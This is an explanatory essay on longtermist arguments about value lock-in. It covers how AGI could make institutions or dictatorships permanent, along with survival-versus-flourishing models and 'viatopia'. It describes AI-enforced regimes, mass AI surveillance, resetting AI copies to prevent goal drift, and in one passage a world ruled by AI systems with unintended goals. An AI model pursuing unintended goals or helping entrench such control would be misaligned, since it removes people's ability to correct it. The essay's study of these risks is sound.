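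Nobody has controlled the future for long, partly because rulers die, their successors think differently, and institutions stray from their founders' aims. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all three limits.

A world government that wanted to preserve its constitution forever could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that AGI in charge of an army and police force of loyal machines. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places. As the working copies learned and changed, it could start up the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military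 AI was loyal to the treaty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could much more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal.

Very long lives would also help rulers keep power. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The evidence that death limits tyranny is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Long life would probably add much to a ruler's time in power only if the ruler had also dealt with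 coups and wars.

People may also be able to choose their successors' preferences. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences are chosen by their makers, and a dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to approve of the regime. Mistaken values could also last without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If morality advances the same way, people who made sure that every new mind shared their norms would end that progress, perhaps without meaning to.

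*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies a related risk with a mathematical model of how norms change when people use AI frequently. In the model, values can become locked in if the AI's own values don't adapt as society changes.

Finally, people might edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence. Someone could also adopt a preference, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher, together with a desire to keep it.

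### Why there might be fewer shocks

New technology has often upset settled ways of life, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear once society had discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid many mistakes, and a single dominant power would have no foreign rivals to fear.

Without a dominant power, borders might still become fixed if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill thinks is more likely than not. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light-years in full view of the defender, and would know only where its targets had been years before. The defender could surround the system with dust, which would devastate anything travelling near the speed of light, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain.

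In that case, the first settlers could keep what they claimed for as long as they liked. A bad rule for dividing space would do permanent damage. If governments auctioned the stars, for example, whoever was richest at the time could stay powerful indefinitely. Later trades and gifts would still start from that first division.

But values could change even if borders didn't, because ideas could still spread between systems, as MacAskill notes. The defenders' advantage may also be temporary, as it was with castles and trenches, which attackers eventually learned to overcome.

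### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers could make their system permanent in stages. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government are at first fairly sure of keeping power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended life expectancy faster than they aged.

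How well this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Here are three made-up regimes:

| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 150 years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 21% | Practically 0 |
| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 66% | 6% |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each later one | 82% | 81% |

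In general, if *h*(*s*) is the risk per year at time *s*, the chance of still being in power at time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*s*) d*s*)

A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its risk of collapse, integrated over all time, is finite. That requires the yearly risk to fall faster than 1/*t*. The second regime's risk falls at about that rate, so the regime will almost certainly collapse eventually, although this could take billions of years. The third regime's risk falls faster, and the regime has an 81% chance of never collapsing.

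Finnveden and colleagues describe the same gradual process, which a group could start without having the full technology, paying the full cost, or having decided which values to preserve. They add that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will probably enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years is about one in 22,000.

MacAskill suspects that escape velocity is already possible. The American founders' liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the United States led in AI, and if AI-enforced institutions embodied those values, the founders would have steered the very long-term future.

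His argument shows why rulers would keep trying to stay in power, since power is useful for almost any goal. It is much less clear whether each period in power would secure a longer one, and the example assumes without argument that it would.

### What a very stable institution would need

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that extreme stability is feasible, not that it is likely. They make three claims, all of which assume AGI:

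| Claim | Method | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| People can preserve detailed values without losing information | Digital minds, error correction and copies in many places | Errors in different copies are independent, and no disaster destroys every copy |
| An institution can faithfully pursue those values | Testing AI systems, supervising them and resetting them to earlier versions | Somebody learns how to give AI the intended goals and keep them stable |
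| The institution can last for millions and perhaps trillions of years | Military dominance and surveillance | Most of the world's economic and military powers support it, and no stronger aliens arrive |

The first claim is the most secure. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion. Storing whole minds would also preserve much more than writing does. A stored mind could answer questions about a technology it had never imagined, which the people who wrote the Bible can't do.

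The third claim also looks plausible once an institution is dominant. Natural disasters wouldn't be much of a threat to machines that don't need sunlight or food. At the extreme, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain, so watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year. If prices fell tenfold per decade, which is within the historical range, the cost would be about $7 trillion a year after 20 years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

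They are less sure of the second claim. An AI has to keep learning to act well, and what it learns might change its goals. Their remedy is to start several fresh copies of the original for any important decision, brief each one differently, and have them compare conclusions. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, a sufficiently cautious institution could ban that argument, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether. A civilisation that did this might stay the same for millions of years, but might not develop the technology to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

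Finnveden and colleagues think that if nobody learns to control an AI's goals, the result is more likely to be a world ruled by AI systems with goals nobody intended than a return to ordinary human politics, in which later generations can fix mistakes. Rule by such systems could itself be a lasting mistake.

### What the objections leave standing

*Past attempts at permanence failed.* Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. Loyal AI would remove two of the usual causes of collapse, the deaths of leaders and the defection of soldiers. It wouldn't by itself stop a foreign invasion, which ended both regimes. But some attempts to destroy rival values have succeeded. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209, and by 1350 the sect had vanished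 from Europe.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson (2022) argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and software "consistently rots" although it never ages. Error correction wouldn't solve this, because even an unchanged program can stop working if the systems around it change.

The same could happen to a constitution. If it protects "persons" and a new kind of mind appears, even a perfect copy of the original judge will have to decide a question the constitution's drafters never considered. The resets and comparisons should remove accidental drift, but they can't always distinguish drift from learning. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions that keep doing philosophy might all end up behaving similarly, for example if moral realism is true. In that case, a mistaken value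 could last only in an institution that refused to examine it.

Hanson thinks MacAskill's predictions depend on one power taking over the world, and he doubts that a single AI could race ahead of all its rivals. His objection still holds, because the AI mechanisms can protect a dominant power but don't explain how it became dominant. MacAskill replies that if AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead could become decisive, and that lock-in could also happen within separate countries or star systems.

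A reader of MacAskill's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* doubted that one culture could dominate many star systems, because messages between them would take years and the settlements' cultures would diverge. Finnveden and colleagues reply that every expedition could carry the same values, protected against copying errors, and rules for resolving later differences. This works only if a single institution controls all the expeditions.

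Hanson also expects any earthly power to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens are the main exception to their argument. Still, such a power could do great harm or good in that time.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* shows that reaching a good state makes a lasting difference only if both that state and the worse alternative would last. If the worse alternative didn't last, society would have reached the good state anyway.

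Suppose a flawed society has a 0.01% chance each year of correcting its flaw, and a sound one has a 0.1% chance each year of falling into the same flaw. The flaw lasts 10,000 years on average. But the difference between starting flawed and starting sound shrinks by 0.11% a year, so avoiding the flaw now gains only about 900 sound years in total. Lock-in could bring both rates close to zero, but avoiding a mistake makes most of the future sound only if the sound society would also last.

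The loss of civilisation through human extinction might also not be permanent. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling our part of the universe. So there might be roughly a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours.

The AI mechanisms are a weaker answer to Tarsney's other worry, that people may be unable to tell which actions will have lasting good effects. He cites research by Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance within about five years, but stayed above it. In Tarsney's models, the case for focusing on the far future looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous value.

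*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. If that is right, the chance of a lasting effect isn't tiny, but someone trying to improve the outcome still has to know which changes would make it better.

### Preserving a good future

Suppose a society alternates between good centuries worth 90 units and bad ones worth 10. Over a long enough time it will average about 50, whatever anyone does today. Now suppose instead that this century has an even chance of being good or bad, and that its condition will last forever. The expected average is still 50, but raising the chance of a good century from 50% to 60% adds 8 units to the expected value of every century that follows.

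Persistence therefore makes early choices matter more without making the future better or worse on average. Other facts might change that average. For example, MacAskill thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than the average person to be sadistic or psychopathic.

The same methods could protect basic rights or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could be changed only by a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might need some of the same tools as a dictatorship, but it would leave people free to correct their mistakes.

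Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to hold back competition while people deliberate could itself cause lock-in. MacAskill now proposes making new global institutions explicitly temporary, which would reduce the danger if those in charge gave up power on schedule.

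## Choosing between safety and quality

Someone who wants the long-run future to go well can try to help humanity survive, or try to improve the future it will have if it does. Both take money and talent, and some policies help with one at the expense of the other. How to divide the effort depends largely on how far an ordinary future in which humanity survives would fall short of the best one.

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell reduce the choice to two numbers. *Surviving* (S) is the chance that nothing this century locks humanity into a future of near-zero value. *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if nothing does, on the usual scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. They treat the chance of surviving later centuries as fixed and leave it out, so the expected value of the future is roughly proportional to

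S × F

"Near-zero" means within 0.001 of zero. On a view without limits, the common-sense utopia might be worth 0.0001, so a civilisation that locked it in would count as having failed to survive. A civilisation locked into astronomical suffering would count as having survived, because the value of its future is far from zero. MacAskill and Trammell admit that their division can be unintuitive, but they couldn't find a better one.

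### Removing risk or raising quality

In the main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, which MacAskill says is close to what he believes:

| Change | S | F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Remove all risk | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Raise quality slightly | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2% |
| Perfect the future | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72% |

Removing every risk of catastrophe adds 2% of the best feasible future's value, and so does raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5%. Perfecting the future adds 36 times as much. For other inputs, the gain from perfecting the future divided by the gain from removing all risk is

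S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

| S | F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

An easygoing liberal might accept one of the first two rows, and would then see safety as at least as big a problem as quality. MacAskill and Trammell think the ratio is around 100. So the dispute about whether eutopia is a narrow target matters a lot to anyone deciding what to work on.

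But the ratio exaggerates what anyone could hope to gain, because raising F to 100% would require every surviving future to be as good as the best one in ten thousand. Small improvements favour quality by a smaller margin. When S is 80% and F is 10%, one more percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as one more point of S.

### Which worlds a rescue saves

Preventing a catastrophe is less valuable if the worlds that need saving tend to be badly run. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. In the well-run state, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future is worth 0.19. In the badly run state, the risk is 38% and a surviving future is worth 0.01. Averaged over the two states, the risk is 20% and the quality is 0.10, as in the main example.

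But someone who has just prevented a catastrophe should be 95% confident that her world is badly run, since 38 out of every 40 catastrophes would happen in that state. The future she has saved is worth only

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

or about a fifth of what she might have assumed. Removing all risk then adds about 0.4% of the best feasible future's value instead of 2%, and perfecting the future adds about 185 times as much as that.

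The figures are invented, and the correlation could be reversed. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, AI might become dangerous sooner, but a given amount of computing could also produce more value. The worlds in most danger would then have the most potential value. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing than the first argument but call the matter debatable.

### When safety lowers quality

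Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb called *Maxipok*: people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against it with an example. Terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would remove that risk, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable forever. If the future would otherwise be worth *K*, the government changes its expected value by

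0.01 × *K* − 0.05 × *K* = −0.04 × *K*

Someone following maxipok would choose the government anyway. In this example, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, as in MacAskill's main example, should welcome a government that could remove all of it for the same loss of quality.

Maxipok would be a good rule if nearly all futures were either almost worthless or almost ideal, because then little except a catastrophe could change the outcome much. The paper's main objection is that different groups might divide up space. If one group creates the best possible things in 30% of the galaxies, and the others create almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% as much as an ideal one. Raising that group's share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

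### How much extra effort could achieve

The bigger problem may be the worse one to work on, because other people may already be solving it or nobody may be able to. Most people don't want to die, so MacAskill and Trammell expect them to spend far more on safety as the dangers become clear. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, if a catastrophe would kill every American, cutting its risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion in total. But hardly anyone would pay for better use of distant galaxies. MacAskill and Trammell guess that quality is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival.

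The same indifference makes progress harder. Warning people about a danger they already fear is easier than making them care about something new, and some will resist because they would lose something, as they might if digital beings had rights. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research, but dividing up outer space fairly would take laws and perhaps treaties. Some of these questions will also become urgent only when AI is far more capable. By then, AI systems could do much of the work, and today's efforts might be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell guess that quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival.

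They also give reasons for hope. Ten years ago there was little anyone could do about the risk of AI taking over, and both were sceptical that this would change. Since then, research and new organisations have made the problem much easier to work on. People could begin working on quality in the same way, starting with small versions of the later problems, such as deciding which values to give current AI systems or who may mine asteroids.

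Their other argument for hope fits badly with their own estimate. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem that is ten times less tractable then needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. They conclude that problems which seem tractable at all rarely differ enormously in tractability. But a problem 100 times less tractable would be practically hopeless, because it would need 100 doublings, or about 10³⁰ times the resources. The lower end of their range fits better with the rest of their case. A participant in the EA Forum's *Discussion Thread* on extinction and the value of the future also suspected that improving the future is not much less tractable than preventing extinction.

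MacAskill and Trammell think the neglect of work on quality roughly cancels out its low tractability. That would leave only the difference in scale, making quality about 100 times as important as survival. Yet they conclude only that quality is at least comparable in importance. Their caution seems right, because the tractability figure is a guess about a field that barely exists, and MacAskill calls low tractability the strongest argument against his view.

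### Comparing value across moral views

F also depends on which moral view is correct. Someone who isn't sure could average the values that different views give, with more weight on the views she finds more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill try this with three utilitarian views and equal confidence in each:

| Future | No bounds | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
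| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The utopia averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. By this method, a guaranteed utopia is as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. The two authors then compare two options:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
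|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If eutopia is worth 1 and "dystopia" means the worst feasible future, the safety-focused option averages 0.53 and the upside-focused option averages −333.

That gap comes from a single entry, the −10,000. The upside-focused option wins by 0.60 to 0.05 on the view with no bounds, while the safety-focused option wins by 0.77 to 0.60 on the view with both bounds. Someone who split her confidence equally between these two views would choose the upside-focused option, but she would have to switch if she gave the third view as little as a 0.02% chance.

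The averages also rely on an arbitrary choice. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view assumes that the difference between those outcomes is equally large on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill show why this is hard to believe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, that makes the best feasible future over a billion times better than it had seemed, relative to a fixed benefit such as curing a disease. If the best future must still be worth 1, the cure is now worth less than a billionth of what it was, and the unbounded view has almost no effect on whether to pursue it. It seems absurd that discovering a larger universe should reduce the influence of the view on which size matters most.

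Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two better methods. *Variance normalisation* rescales each view's values so that their spread across possible futures is the same for every view, and no view has more at stake in general than any other. To apply it, we choose a probability for each future, calculate the standard deviation of value on each view, and divide that view's values by it. With the assumptions they chose, the safety-focused option comes out slightly ahead of the other.

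*Pairwise normalisation* starts from something that two views agree about. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both count each extra unit of suffering in full, so their worst futures should both be worth −10,000. On the unbounded view, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, which makes it worth 10,000 and the common-sense utopia worth 1. The two bounded views agree about good futures, so their figures don't change.

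Here is how the two options score under each method. For variance normalisation, the chance of the best feasible future is 10%, the chance of the utopia is 45%, and the chance of the worst future is either 1% or 0.1%, with extinction otherwise. Only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Method | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction at 0, best future at 1 | 0.53 | −333 |
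| Variance, worst future has a 1% chance | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Variance, worst future has a 0.1% chance | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

Under variance normalisation, the winner depends on how likely the worst future is in the chosen distribution. When that future is rarer, values on the third view are less spread out, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the −10,000 by less. Under the pairwise method, the upside-focused option wins clearly, but the result again depends on one view. If the two bounded views share the remaining confidence equally, the upside-focused option wins whenever confidence in the unbounded view is above about 8%.

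Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude only that unbounded views should usually have the most influence when all the options are better than extinction, and they mention one way to resist even this. On unbounded views, the most important possible worlds are those where people could create far more value than anyone can in ours, perhaps even infinite value. If the influence of these views were concentrated on those worlds, they would have very little influence on decisions in this one.

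*Beyond Existential Risk* raises another problem. Some of these methods can give extreme views unlimited influence. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the view that the best uses of resources are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, a 0.1% chance to 100,000 times, a 0.01% chance to 10 million times, and so on. These views add 10, then 100, then 1,000 to the expected value of the best uses. The total grows without limit, so she would end up basing every decision on the views she finds least credible.

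### Futures worse than extinction

The model assumes that F is positive. If surviving futures are worse than extinction on average, raising the chance of survival does harm.

Small amounts of very bad things could bring this about. Suppose the good things in surviving futures are worth 0.10 on average, and a small share of resources goes to producing the worst things possible. If value is linear and bads get MacAskill's tentative 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, F falls to zero when that share reaches 2.5% at a weight of 4, or 1% at a weight of 10.

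MacAskill and Trammell note that worlds with a high risk of extinction may also have a high risk of threats and terrible suffering. If a surviving future in their badly run state were worth −0.01 instead of 0.01, the average quality of the two states would still be 0.09. But the future saved by preventing a catastrophe would be worth 0.95 × (−0.01) + 0.05 × 0.19, which is zero.

How heavily such futures should count depends partly on whether there is a limit to how bad things can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia", in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. Someone could prevent it by using a technology that might painlessly end civilisation first, but might instead create ten times as many suffering beings. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, they should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%.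 (The paper gives the figure as below 10%, apparently because the two outcomes were swapped.) If the infernotopia is already at least 99% as bad as anything can be, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Few people would accept the gamble at those odds, which is a good reason to doubt that badness has a low limit.

MacAskill suspects that pursuing great futures is generally more important than reducing *s-risks* (risks of astronomical suffering), though he is far from certain. He expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of terrible things. He also notes that many people who worked on s-risks came to believe they couldn't tell which actions would help. But where the worst things can be reduced, doing so could be a very efficient way to raise F. If the worst things count 10 times as much as the best, cutting their share of resources from 1% to 0.5% adds as much value as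 devoting another 5% of resources to the best things.

### Steady improvement or a distant ideal

A reader in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that most efforts to reach a narrow target will fail, so it might be wiser to aim for something easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine an expedition to an island. The reader instead pictured society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, with a crew that should improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. Both approaches will probably miss the island, but improving the ship does some good along the way.

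Suppose the future is on course to be worth 0.10. Steady reform would raise that to 0.15. An all-out attempt at eutopia would yield 0.90 if it succeeded, but only 0.05 if it failed. The attempt is better than reform on average only if its chance of success is above about 12%.

Moorhouse granted part of the objection. The strategy with the best chance of a great future might be to give one person all the power and hope she chooses well, and he finds it fairly plausible that such strategies are worse on average. He said that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is meant only as a rough guide to what is best in expectation. This guide would miss the benefit of raising the future's value from 0.10 to 0.40 for certain, which would quadruple the value without making a mostly-great future any more likely.

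He also sympathised with people who find it fanatical to bet on a slim chance of a great future, and repeated that the option with the most expected value need not be the right choice. He hoped the two approaches would lead to similar actions in practice. Concentrated power, for example, looks bad under both.

The reader was less sure that they would coincide and pointed to the philosopher Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Gaus describes a situation he calls "the Choice", in which the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. A walker who climbs the nearest hill may have to come down again to reach the highest mountain. If society can lock itself in at the top of the hill, as some think AI will allow, a good reform could prevent it from ever reaching the ideal.

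### Viatopia

MacAskill's answer, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), is to aim for "viatopia" (from the Latin *via*), a state from which society is well placed to find its way to a near-best future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know which way to go, but they can still head for higher ground and look around.

MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians aim for a society they consider ideal, but past utopias mostly look terrible to later generations. Protopians (the futurist Kevin Kelly's term) have no grand vision and fix the most urgent problems one by one, as the philosopher Karl Popper also recommended. MacAskill thinks this approach won't be enough if *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than the best humans at everything, brings many huge problems at once and people have to decide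 which come first.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things any rational person wants, whatever else she wants, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes a similar list for societies, which includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to trade and avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many possible futures open and help people reflect on their values. One version is the "long reflection", which he and Toby Ord have promoted, in which a society safe from disaster works out what a good future would be before committing to one.

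A note to the essay's forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, today's society has an expected value of 0.08 and falls far short, but if both are 80%, its expected value is 0.64 and it already qualifies. This fits MacAskill's remark to 80,000 Hours that viatopia isn't very interesting if eutopia is easy to reach, because we would probably get there anyway.

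The exact definition is looser than the idea behind it. A society with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of the best feasible future would qualify, even though MacAskill's list calls for very little risk. A society certain to end up with exactly half the best possible value would also qualify.

The host at 80,000 Hours asked whether viatopia was a vacuous idea, since it seems to mean only that we should get to a place from which we are likely to do well. MacAskill replied that it is a framework for organising thought, but that it leads to different decisions. A utopian might build an AI that pursues her favourite moral theory and put it in charge. A protopian might rush to build superintelligence because it could cure diseases. Someone aiming for viatopia would avoid putting such an AI in charge, and might accept a delay in building superintelligence to reduce the risk of a permanent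 mistake. She would also want to spread power widely, whereas many people who worry about extinction would rather have a few actors, or even one, guide humanity through the danger.

MacAskill also uses the term "lock-out" for decisions that bind society in order to keep its options open. His example is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Whoever leaves first may be impossible to overtake, and he doesn't think today's society is ready to decide how to divide up space.

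Delaying AI is more contentious, even among people who share these aims. In the *Better Futures discussion thread*, one commenter argued for pausing AI development now, because many chances to improve the future come early in the transition and few people are ready to use them. Another thought that a pause about two years later, when AI could help solve the problems, might do ten times as much good. The first replied that an early pause could make a later one more likely.

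In a comment on the forum version, David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. The comparison with higher ground is a partial answer, since people with very different goals can agree that knowledge and safety are useful. But people disagree much more about how to reflect and deliberate. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that they can't even agree on which arguments are better, and that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. He thinks a solution may require a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy should work, one convincing enough that everyone accepts it.

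Another reader, Simon, suggested using markets, with governments preventing monopolies and taxing harmful side effects. Ord pointed out that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for 8 billion can meet that standard. Simon agreed that redistribution would have to be part of the plan, which means people would still have to decide who should get what.
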